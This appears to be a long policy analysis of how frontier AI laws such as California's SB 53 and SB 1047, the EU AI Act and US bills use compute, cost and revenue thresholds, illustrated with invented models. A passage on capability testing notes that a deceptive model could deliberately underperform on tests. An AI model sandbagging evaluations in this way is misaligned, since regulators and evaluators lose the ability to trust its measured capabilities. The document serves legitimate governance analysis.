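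Revenue is easier to measure than AI spending because companies already keep audited accounts of it. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "attributable to" AI development, training, security and evaluation, whether the company expenses them immediately or spreads them over several years. Companies therefore can't lower the figure by spreading out the costs, but a cloud company whose engineers and data centres serve many products would still have to decide how much of their cost to attribute to AI.

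With money thresholds, as with compute thresholds, a small increase can bring a large jump in duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports some observers' worry that SB 53 creates such a "regulatory cliff". A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million becomes subject to the framework and regular risk summary requirements, and exposed to penalties, all at once. Tiers make each step smaller. The Institute for Law & AI's *Commentary* on a draft of the California expert report recommends tiers, exemptions and carve-outs, and describes compute as an excellent initial filter that works best in combination with other tools.

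### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the main trigger should be the company rather than the model. They propose applying frontier rules to companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a high threshold, for example $1 billion a year. The largest banks receive extra supervision on a similar basis.

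They argue that a company's total spending is less sensitive to the counting choices that gave Bramling's second model totals from 7.0 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, because it includes experiments, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and staff. It also changes less when developers find a new way to turn compute into capability. They also argue that some dangers arise inside the company. Thieves may take research secrets that belong to no particular model, and a company may use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Good security and internal oversight protect against both, and a company can hardly have them for one model but not the next.

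SB 53 already places many of its duties on the company as a whole. Once one model takes a large developer over the law's threshold, the developer must have a framework for the whole organisation and report on its internal use of models.

The main objection to a spending test is that a company's spending can be a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A carmaker may spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon, while a small company may build a capable model cheaply, with a better method or by distilling another company's model. Adding a compute condition excludes the carmaker, but the spending test still misses the small company. SB 53's findings acknowledge, in a passage reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic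 risk and need further legislation.

Some proposals combine all three kinds of test. A proposed California voter initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists company measures such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 AI staff, alongside 10^26 operations. It also requires the company to have systems with frontier capabilities. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, describes a proposal of this kind in which a new state commission would define the capability threshold. The hardest question would therefore be left to a body that doesn't exist yet, while the company measures could take effect at once.

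A law could also limit how a company uses its compute. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's administration recommended that the state gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not law. The podcaster Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the cap would apply to the computing power a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. To enforce it, the state would have to measure how a company divides its compute between uses, which is harder than adding up the compute for one training run.

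### How the number can change

American texts differ on who may change the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department raise or lower the figures or replace them with another test. An early version of SB 53 similarly let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. Only the legislature can now change California's threshold.

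The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out what the review clause requires. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law covers it. A test of finished models can't meet that last preference, and at present it would do badly on simplicity too. The clause therefore favours keeping compute, or some other countable input, even before the department has looked at the evidence.

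The clause also directs the department to define frontier models so that the law covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A compute threshold that follows this instruction rises as leading models grow, so a model that was at the frontier in 2026 could fall outside the law in 2029 even though its capabilities had not changed.

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until June 2026. As of August, the official register entry for these reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. The November recommendations on shutdown powers and self-improvement came from a different agency, under an order from the governor, and do not replace this review. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the choice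 of which companies the law covers among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

The Great American AI Act draft would have the head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make yearly recommendations on the key definitions, beginning by 2028. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the numbers by regulation, with a review at least every two years and 180 days' notice before a change takes effect.

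That restriction conflicts with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and only those, while accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for the same result. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26 model in four years with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. If today's model is dangerous enough to cover, the efficiency criterion would then call for a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set. The restriction gives developers certainty, because a regulation could release them from the law but never bring them into it. The public bears the risk, because if models trained with less compute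 became dangerous, only a new act of Congress could bring them under the law.

An agency given power in both directions may lack the expertise to use it well, and companies may not know what the rule will be next year. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that lawmakers can address these concerns by setting a timetable and procedure for reviews and giving a competent body the resources to carry them out. California has a timetable and a named department, but the department can only advise. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, by a regulation that the European Parliament or the member states may block, and South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending its decree.

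## Was compute chosen because capabilities could not be measured?

All nine texts compared above use compute to decide which models they cover, although the harms they address come from what models can do. The usual explanation is that lawmakers had little choice, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody could measure dangerous capabilities well enough for a legal duty to depend on the result. As a numbered argument it goes like this:

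1. A trigger works only if the developer and the regulator can both tell whether a model meets it before the duty falls due.
2. Training compute passes that test.
3. Training compute tracks capability closely enough to stand in for it.
4. In 2023 and 2024 no measure of capability passed the test.
5. The law should therefore use compute.

The argument could be sound without being the one that persuaded lawmakers, so the premises and the history need separate treatment.

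### When the answer has to be known

The first premise, that a company should be able to tell whether the law covers a model it has only planned, is the least controversial. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal from researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made this a requirement for any legal definition because they expected regulation to cover the development of models as well as their release. They suggested basing the definition on how a developer makes a model (its data, algorithms and compute) instead of on the finished model's test results.

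How much this rules out depends on the duty. Developers must notify the EU based on an estimate made before the main run, so only something they plan in advance can trigger that duty. California's transparency report is due when a company releases a model, and a capability trigger could work there because the company has had time to test the model. The first premise therefore supports compute more strongly in Europe than in California. Even in California, though, developers can prepare better if they learn early that a law covers them, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. A company of forty people like Bramling might need months to set up incident reporting.

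### The case for compute

In 2024, Heim and Koessler listed six advantages of training compute as a regulatory measure and then judged capability tests on the same six points.

| Point of comparison | Training compute | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Indirect | Closer, but still imperfect |
| Ease of measurement | Simple and cheap to calculate | Difficult and costly, with no agreed method |
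| Resistance to evasion | Hard to cut without weakening the model | Easy to game |
| Available before training | Developers can estimate it | Only unreliable forecasts |
| Outside checking | Cloud providers can confirm it | Regulators lacked the expertise |
| Link to the developer's resources | Rises with spending | Also rises with spending |

A compute threshold is hard to evade because, with a given design and training method, fewer operations produce a weaker model. Bramling could stay under 10^25 operations by training less, but its model would be less capable, which is roughly the law's aim. A benchmark score lacks this protection, since Bramling could train its model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability the test is supposed to detect. Distillation weakens this advantage of compute.

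*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) adds that compute is essential to training, so every developer of a leading model has a figure to report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that these figures usually differ by orders of magnitude between developers, so most companies can tell whether a law covers them even if some counting rules are unsettled.

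The second premise is weaker for dishonest companies and for companies near the threshold, such as Bramling, whose compute total depends on the counting rules. Ansari concludes that the Biden order showed that compute reporting is workable for administrators, but that its accuracy has not been tested with companies that want to mislead them.

### The scaling evidence

The main evidence for the third premise is the research on scaling laws, which Anderljung and colleagues reviewed in July 2023. By then researchers had repeatedly found that more training compute lowered loss and improved performance on many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that the number of operations correlated with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, which gave good reason to think it also correlated with the chance of dangerous capabilities.

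The link to any particular ability was much looser. Language models had suddenly become better at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while their overall performance rose smoothly. Some researchers called these jumps a mirage produced by the scoring. If a test gives credit only for the exact answer, a model that gets steadily closer will seem to learn the skill suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exact answers are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which smoother score would predict success. This was a serious problem for lawmakers worried about weapons, because they could not use a loss curve to predict how much compute it would take before a model could help someone make a pathogen.

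The same gap is also an argument for using compute as the trigger, because a law that covers every unusually large model does not depend on predicting dangerous abilities. If such abilities can appear without warning, a law that relies on prediction will often apply too late.

A fixed number of operations also produces more capable models each year as algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a formula could lower the threshold automatically, based on how well new models do on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. None of the nine texts includes such a formula. A formula would partly bring back the problem that compute was supposed to avoid, because someone would have to choose benchmarks that companies could not game.

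Later assessments still support a modest version of the premise. In April 2025 the Institute for Law & AI found that training compute correlated strongly with advanced capabilities, even though developers were getting better results by letting models use more compute when answering. When models used the same amount of compute to answer, those with more training compute tended to do better. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but argues that they do not govern what happens after training. Training compute therefore tracks capability well enough to identify models for closer examination, which is how Heim and Koessler propose using it.

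### Capability testing in 2023 and 2024

Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was "no rigorous method" for reliably predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. This does not by itself show that testers could not measure a finished model's capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues were also pessimistic about testing finished models. They considered exhaustive testing nearly impossible because a general-purpose model can attempt such a wide range of tasks. Users kept finding abilities that developers had missed. For example, language models solved problems much better when asked to reason step by step. No broadly capable model yet seemed to have the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues feared, so testers had no confirmed case for checking whether a test would detect them.

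Heim and Koessler were hardly more encouraging a year later. Small changes to the wording of a prompt could change results substantially. Researchers used competing benchmarks for the same skill, including at least three for mathematics. Failing to find a capability was weak evidence that a model lacked it, since a better test might have found it. Research on testing for dangerous capabilities was only about a year old by their count, and regulators had no mature group of independent testers to turn to. A company could choose the tests that suited it or deliberately make its model underperform, and a deceptive model could underperform on its own.

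Yet OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for some dangerous capabilities, and the Biden order told companies above the compute threshold to report their red-teaming results. Such a report can inform an official even if another team would have found something different. But a test that decides who the law covers has to give the developer, the regulator and perhaps a court the same answer, and the tests of the time could not do that.

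Lawmakers could instead have used general performance, which was easier to measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. If a law used this definition to set its scope, Bramling could not know in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released in the meantime. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that some systems might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

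Anderljung and colleagues considered two other ways to define coverage by capability:

- **A regulator's list.** Experts would list dangerous capabilities and revise the list over time. The list might prove too rigid for such fast-moving technology, or regulators might keep extending it until it overburdened developers. It would also leave open which training runs were likely to produce a listed capability.
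- **A comparison with safe models.** The law would cover only models likely to outperform the most capable model already shown to be safe. Coverage would narrow as regulators learned more, but the comparison is hard to make in advance. Bramling might use less compute than the safe model's developer but better data or a new algorithm, and nobody could say with confidence which model would be more capable.

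The fourth premise therefore holds for 2023 and 2024. It does not by itself explain the choice of compute, because lawmakers could have used other quantities, such as the number of parameters, which is just as easy to establish. Heim and Koessler prefer compute because some designs add parameters without adding capability, and developers can remove parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. They also considered *effective compute*, which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms, but advised regulators not to use it for now because the adjustment requires someone to choose a measure of performance.

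### What else lawmakers wanted

The wording of the two earliest laws supports the measurability explanation, since the drafters of both named capability as their concern and used compute to make the law workable. In the Biden order, 10^26 was a placeholder beside a definition based on dangerous tasks. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also requires the Commission to supplement its benchmarks and indicators when necessary as technology develops.

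OpenAI and Microsoft had reasoned similarly in proposals published in May 2023, which Pistillo and colleagues quote. OpenAI suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing very advanced AI. Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate. In July, Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 as their example threshold, and the Biden order adopted the same figure in October. The order's drafters may well have known of these proposals, but the timing does not prove that they acted for the same reasons.

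When the order came out, CIO Dive quoted an unnamed senior administration official who understood that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and described it as aimed mainly at the next generation of models. This helps to explain why the threshold was set at 10^26, but not why it was based on compute, because a law could also set a capability threshold above every existing model. However, the official could hardly have offered the same reassurance about a capability threshold, since nobody had measured the existing models well enough to know whether they would fall below it.

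The EU threshold covered some existing models. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially crossed 10^25, and estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it. No company had officially reported a model above the US threshold.

A compute threshold also seemed likely to spare small companies and pick out those able to pay for compliance. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations costs around $100 million or more. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million for a run of that size and $7 million for one of 10^25, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry is low because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

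But this protection is uneven. The EU's threshold corresponds to $7 million of compute, and a start-up like Bramling might be able to raise that much. The protection also fades as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, 10^26 operations would cost about as much in 2031 as 10^25 did in 2024.

California's legislators used financial thresholds as well as compute to protect small companies. The final version of SB 1047 also required the compute to cost more than $100 million, and a committee later added a revenue condition to SB 53 to protect start-ups. If sparing small companies had been the main aim, a revenue test would have been more direct.

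A capability threshold would also tend to spare small companies, since capability rises with spending too. But Bramling might have to pay for tests to show that a capability trigger does not apply to it, whereas a compute trigger requires only a calculation. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear exemption for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that small and academic developers would have no doubt about their status.

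### How much measurability explains

The California report describes a threshold as a compromise between the concept that should attract scrutiny and the quantity that people can measure. Bommasani and colleagues would start from the purpose of the law. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, the natural way to sort models is by how they perform on tests of those abilities. US law on children's products works like this. A laboratory measures the lead in the product itself, which may not exceed 100 parts per million in any part that a child can reach. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues name three practical problems that may justify a different measure: when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

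On this view, lawmakers would use compute because capability is too hard to measure. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and suggest that it may work best as a first filter. They consider the results of risk evaluations a promising basis for thresholds, but say it is still an open question which evaluations are trustworthy enough.

Their account fits the choices of 2023 and 2024 well. In Heim and Koessler's comparison, compute is easier to measure than capabilities, harder to evade, easier to establish before training and easier for outsiders to check. All four advantages concern whether the law can rely on the measurement. Capability tests are more closely linked to risk, and both measures rise with the developer's spending. On that comparison, a lawmaker who did not care about measurement would have had no reason to prefer compute. Measurability therefore probably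 explains most of the decision not to use capability as the main trigger. It explains less of the decision to use compute rather than another countable quantity, where the scaling evidence mattered more, and very little of why the threshold was set at 10^26.

Even a perfect capability test cannot measure a model before it is trained, so a legislature that wanted notice of large training runs would still have to use compute or a reliable forecast of capability.

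The difficulty of measuring capabilities is a weaker explanation for the later American laws. The California report came out in June 2025, and SB 53 became law that September. SB 53's heavier duties depend on compute and revenue, with no capability test, which suggests concern about how much smaller companies could bear. By then legislators also had an existing compute threshold to copy. New York's switch to California's definitions means that a company has to check only one set of conditions for both states, which would be useful however well anyone could measure capabilities.

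## The definitions in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California's legislature on 7 February 2024 to place safety duties on developers of "covered models". For about four months, the bill defined these models partly by how well they performed. Lawmakers then removed the performance test from the definition but kept duties that depended on what a model might do. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve official versions between February and September, when the final text went to Governor Newsom, who vetoed it.

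### Compute or similar performance

The February version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to show "similar performance" on the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) commonly used to compare leading models. A further clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability", which would have stopped a developer from escaping the law by training its model to do badly on a single test.

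Amendments on 20 March reduced the performance test to a single clause. It covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to match or beat, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the clause as an attempt to future-proof the bill against improving algorithms. The clause would still cover models that reached the same performance with less compute.

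Read literally, the words "in 2024" limited the compute test to training runs from that year, so later models could come under the bill only through their performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that the drafters had meant to delete the words. They did so in the 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and from then on the figure of 10^26 applied in any year.

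### "Hazardous capability"

Neither of these tests asked whether a model was dangerous. That question came up only for models that the bill already covered, through the term "hazardous capability". A covered model had one if people could use it to enable any of these harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
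- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Evaluators call this difference *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. Because the comparison was with having no covered model at all, a developer could not avoid the definition by arguing that a rival's equally dangerous covered model already made the harm easy. The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

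Before training, a developer had to work out whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If it could, it made a "positive safety determination", certified it under penalty of perjury, and avoided most of the bill's duties. Any other developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol naming the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability. After training, the developer ran those tests and could make the determination then.

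The February text also let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than some model that the bill did not cover and that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Anderljung and colleagues had considered a similar comparison with safe models in 2023 and thought it hard to make in advance. Another version from the spring, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

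The dollar figures made hazardous capability hard to test. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that testers would find $500 million of damage "extremely challenging to practically assess". A tester can check whether a model breaks into a simulated power network, but cannot tell from the result how much the damage would cost. The institute wanted the figure removed, but it stayed in the final version of the bill.

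### Objections to the performance clause

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be riskier than large ones. In its analysis, the committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used.

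The bill did not settle this. The February version had referred to industry practice and standards organisations, but the March version named nobody. Nor did it say when to make the comparison, although developers had duties before training, when a model has no scores. According to Wiener, the largest models as of April 2024 had used only about 10^25 operations, so no one could look up how a 10^26 model performed. Benchmarks also go out of use, so by 2027 developers might have been using tests that nobody had run on models from 2024.

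*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also points out that if Congress copied this definition, companies could challenge any figure an agency set for equivalent compute, unless the statute explicitly let the agency decide how much compute was equivalent in a given year. Such challenges would have a better chance since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, which ended the federal courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

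Wiener defended the 10^26 figure by pointing to the scaling evidence, arguing that existing models showed "warning signs" and that it was therefore prudent to test substantially larger ones. The committee defended the purpose of the performance clause, which was to keep models powerful enough to cause critical harms within the bill as the right metrics changed. Wiener did not defend the clause's wording, and promised to clarify how to determine which models it included.

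Supporters also stressed how few companies the bill would affect. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a web page defending the bill, promised that the vast majority of start-ups would have few or no new duties. The performance clause could have broken that promise, because matching the best performance of 2024 would have become cheaper each year, and more small companies could have done so and been covered.

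After the veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* called a clause of this kind "a bit of a fudge", but a necessary one in such a fast-moving industry. That is a reasonable argument for letting a regulator look at a suspicious model, but a weaker one for using the clause to determine whether the bill applies, since Bramling's lawyer would have had to guess.

### Cost, "critical harm" and revisable numbers

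According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024 with the performance clause still in it. The version of 5 June replaced that clause, which had extended the bill to additional models, with a cost test that could only narrow the bill's scope. A covered model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the cost test was designed to exclude models developed by small companies.

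*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* predicted that the $100 million cost test would have no immediate effect, reasoning that any training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than that. At Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the test would already have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26. If prices kept falling at the rate they cite, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 operations by 2031.

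The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, set out the next changes, one of which abolished the limited duty exemption. The Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer needed to train a model to show that it was safe, but had to show this before training. The Senate committee had already pointed out that developers only had to determine whether they could show this, and could train with safeguards if they could not. The Assembly committee still thought it confusing to assess a model before it existed. It also reasoned that a bill that treats models above a compute threshold as inherently risky should not exempt some of them.

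Another amendment replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The committee presented this as a simplification, since the old definition of critical harm only referred to the list under hazardous capability. The list of harms stayed much the same, but the term now described an event that a model might cause or help to cause, rather than a property of the model. The likelihood of such an event depends on safeguards and users as well as on the model.

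The committee also removed the requirement that the harm be much harder to cause without a covered model. It feared that the requirement would exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. A narrower exception for harms from publicly accessible information replaced it. The committee called this exception imperfect, partly because online information might have come from another advanced AI. The final text partly addressed this by counting only information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models.

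The third major amendment let a state body change the compute threshold starting in 2027. The committee thought the threshold might prove too high, if a 10^25 model became capable of critical harm, or too low, if 10^26 models proved harmless and overwhelmed the regulator with paperwork. It was even less sure about fine-tuning. The amended bill left the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate, could begin to change a model's behaviour. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

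The enrolled bill, the version both houses passed, let the state's Government Operations Agency revise the compute thresholds, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which rose only with inflation.

### What the enrolled bill measured

The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) determined which models it covered by the number of computing operations used in training and their cost. A model's capabilities mattered only once it was covered. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. If it did, the developer could not release the model or put it to commercial use. From 2026, developers also needed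 a yearly independent audit.

SB 1047 based developers' duties on what their models could do, but it did not use capabilities to decide which models it covered. Strictly, the duties depended on risk, because the tests could take safeguards into account, but a developer could not judge that risk without testing the model's capabilities.

Two invented models show what the redrafting changed. A company called Bramling finds an efficient new method and uses it to train Wren with 2 × 10^25 operations for $14 million. Wren performs as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A larger company spends $140 million training Heron with 2 × 10^26 operations, but the data is poor, and Heron is weaker than older models that everyone considers harmless. Both companies train their models in 2025, and the table treats each version of the bill as if it were already law.

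| Version | Wren (cheap and strong) | Heron (costly and weak) |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | Covered by its expected performance | Not covered, if "in 2024" is read literally |
| 8 April to May | Covered by its expected performance | Covered; could avoid most duties after testing |
| 5 June | Not covered | Covered; could avoid most duties after testing |
| Enrolled bill | Not covered | Covered, with a protocol and audits; release allowed |

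The April version gives the most sensible result for both models, but it depends on two judgements that nobody had an agreed way to make. Someone would have to establish that Wren was as good as a 10^26 model of 2024, and that Heron had no hazardous capability. Bramling might also argue that its method was too new for anyone to have reasonably expected Wren to perform so well.

Under the enrolled bill, Bramling would have had no duties even if its model Wren could help someone make a pathogen. The agency could not have covered Wren by lowering the compute threshold, because Wren would still have cost far less than $100 million. The Assembly committee had foreseen a milder form of this problem, noting that the legislature itself might have to change the cost test if models trained with 10^26 operations became both cheap and dangerous.

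### Newsom's veto

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, describes a choice between basing regulation on the cost and number of computations and evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and that developers should adopt safety protocols, but he objected to which models the bill covered.

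Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. Wren fits his point about smaller models. A clause in the Senate's version would have covered it, but lawmakers had since removed that clause. The clause would not have helped with specialised models, because a small model trained on DNA sequences could be dangerous and still do badly on general benchmarks. The Biden order covered such models with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models.

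Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was partly right, since Heron's developer would have needed a protocol and an audit even if Heron only sorted email. But his veto message does not mention the part of the bill that did depend on risk, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would not have stopped Heron's release.

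Newsom proposed no test to replace the compute threshold in his veto message. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system is "deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, all of which concern how people use a model. He also wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI capabilities are developing, which would require testing the models themselves. A rule based on capability would need some way to choose which models to test.

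On this last point, Transformer argues that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, which would put many start-ups out of business and mostly cover models that foreseeably pose no such risk. Like Heim and Koessler, it supports using compute as a first filter and test results to decide any restrictions. The enrolled bill came close to that design, though it also imposed security, shutdown and audit duties whatever the tests showed. Newsom was right that the bill's coverage had a gap, but evaluating actual risk "regardless" of size would have required far more of the testing that was unreliable in 2024.

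### What SB 53 kept

When he announced the veto, Newsom said he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on how to proceed, and that work led to the California report of June 2025. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training-cost test with a revenue condition for the heavier duties. It did not restore the performance clause, so it would cover Heron but not Wren, as the enrolled SB 1047 would have done.

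Like SB 1047, SB 53 defines danger by the size of a possible harm, but SB 1047 did not put a number on "mass casualties." An early version of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and the final law lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to the same analysis, SB 53 sets no specific standards for developers' safety plans, whereas SB 1047 would have required a protocol good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care.

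Incident reports, whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute also carried over. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the power to revise the compute threshold by regulation were dropped.

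## Which models a compute threshold misses and which it catches needlessly

SB 53 would cover Heron, a large but weak model, and leave out Wren, a small but strong one. Both models are invented, so they show only that such errors can happen. How often they happen depends on how closely training compute tracks a model's capabilities. Since 2023, developers have found several ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. The largest training runs have also kept growing, so more models exceed a fixed threshold each year, whether or not they are dangerous.

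### The same capability from fewer operations

Better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. If that number falls by a factor r every year, a capability that took C operations at the start takes C / r^t operations after t years.

The Biden order set its 10^26 threshold in October 2023. If r is 3, a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations at that time takes 10^26 / 27, or about 4 × 10^24, three years later, which is less than half the EU threshold. If r is 6, it takes about 5 × 10^23. At the threefold rate, Bramling's first model, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would come close in capability to the models that worried the order's drafters, and no frontier law would cover it.

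Nobody knows r with any confidence, however. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6 when the training data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a rate of 2.83, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate directly from individual models and gets results from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but warns that it has little data and that the method is quite unreliable. The highest overall estimate here is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

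| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Operations in October 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 |

A single A100 could perform the last number of operations in about two and a half weeks, so the sixtyfold rate can hardly hold for three years. The rate measures how fast other developers match a capability that a leading model already has, which they probably do partly by learning from the leader's outputs.

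*The Price of Progress* (2025) also gets about threefold, but from the falling price of running open models. That is only indirect support, because it concerns the cost of using a model, not training one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data instead of new algorithms.

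The move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. How much either change helps depends on the scale of the training run. If this is true of algorithmic advances generally, a company training with 4 × 10^24 operations benefits less from them than one training with 10^26, and fewer small models reach dangerous capabilities than the simple formula implies.

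This uncertainty affects how long a threshold lasts. If the compute required falls threefold a year, the capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would have dropped below the EU's 10^25 line in about November 2025. If it falls 1.6-fold a year, that would happen in 2028. *The Closing Window* (2026), which reports published rates from 3 to 60, concludes that a threshold must be lowered if dangerous models can be trained beneath it. It warns that the required compute may eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that lowering the threshold would then no longer help.

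### Distillation and post-training

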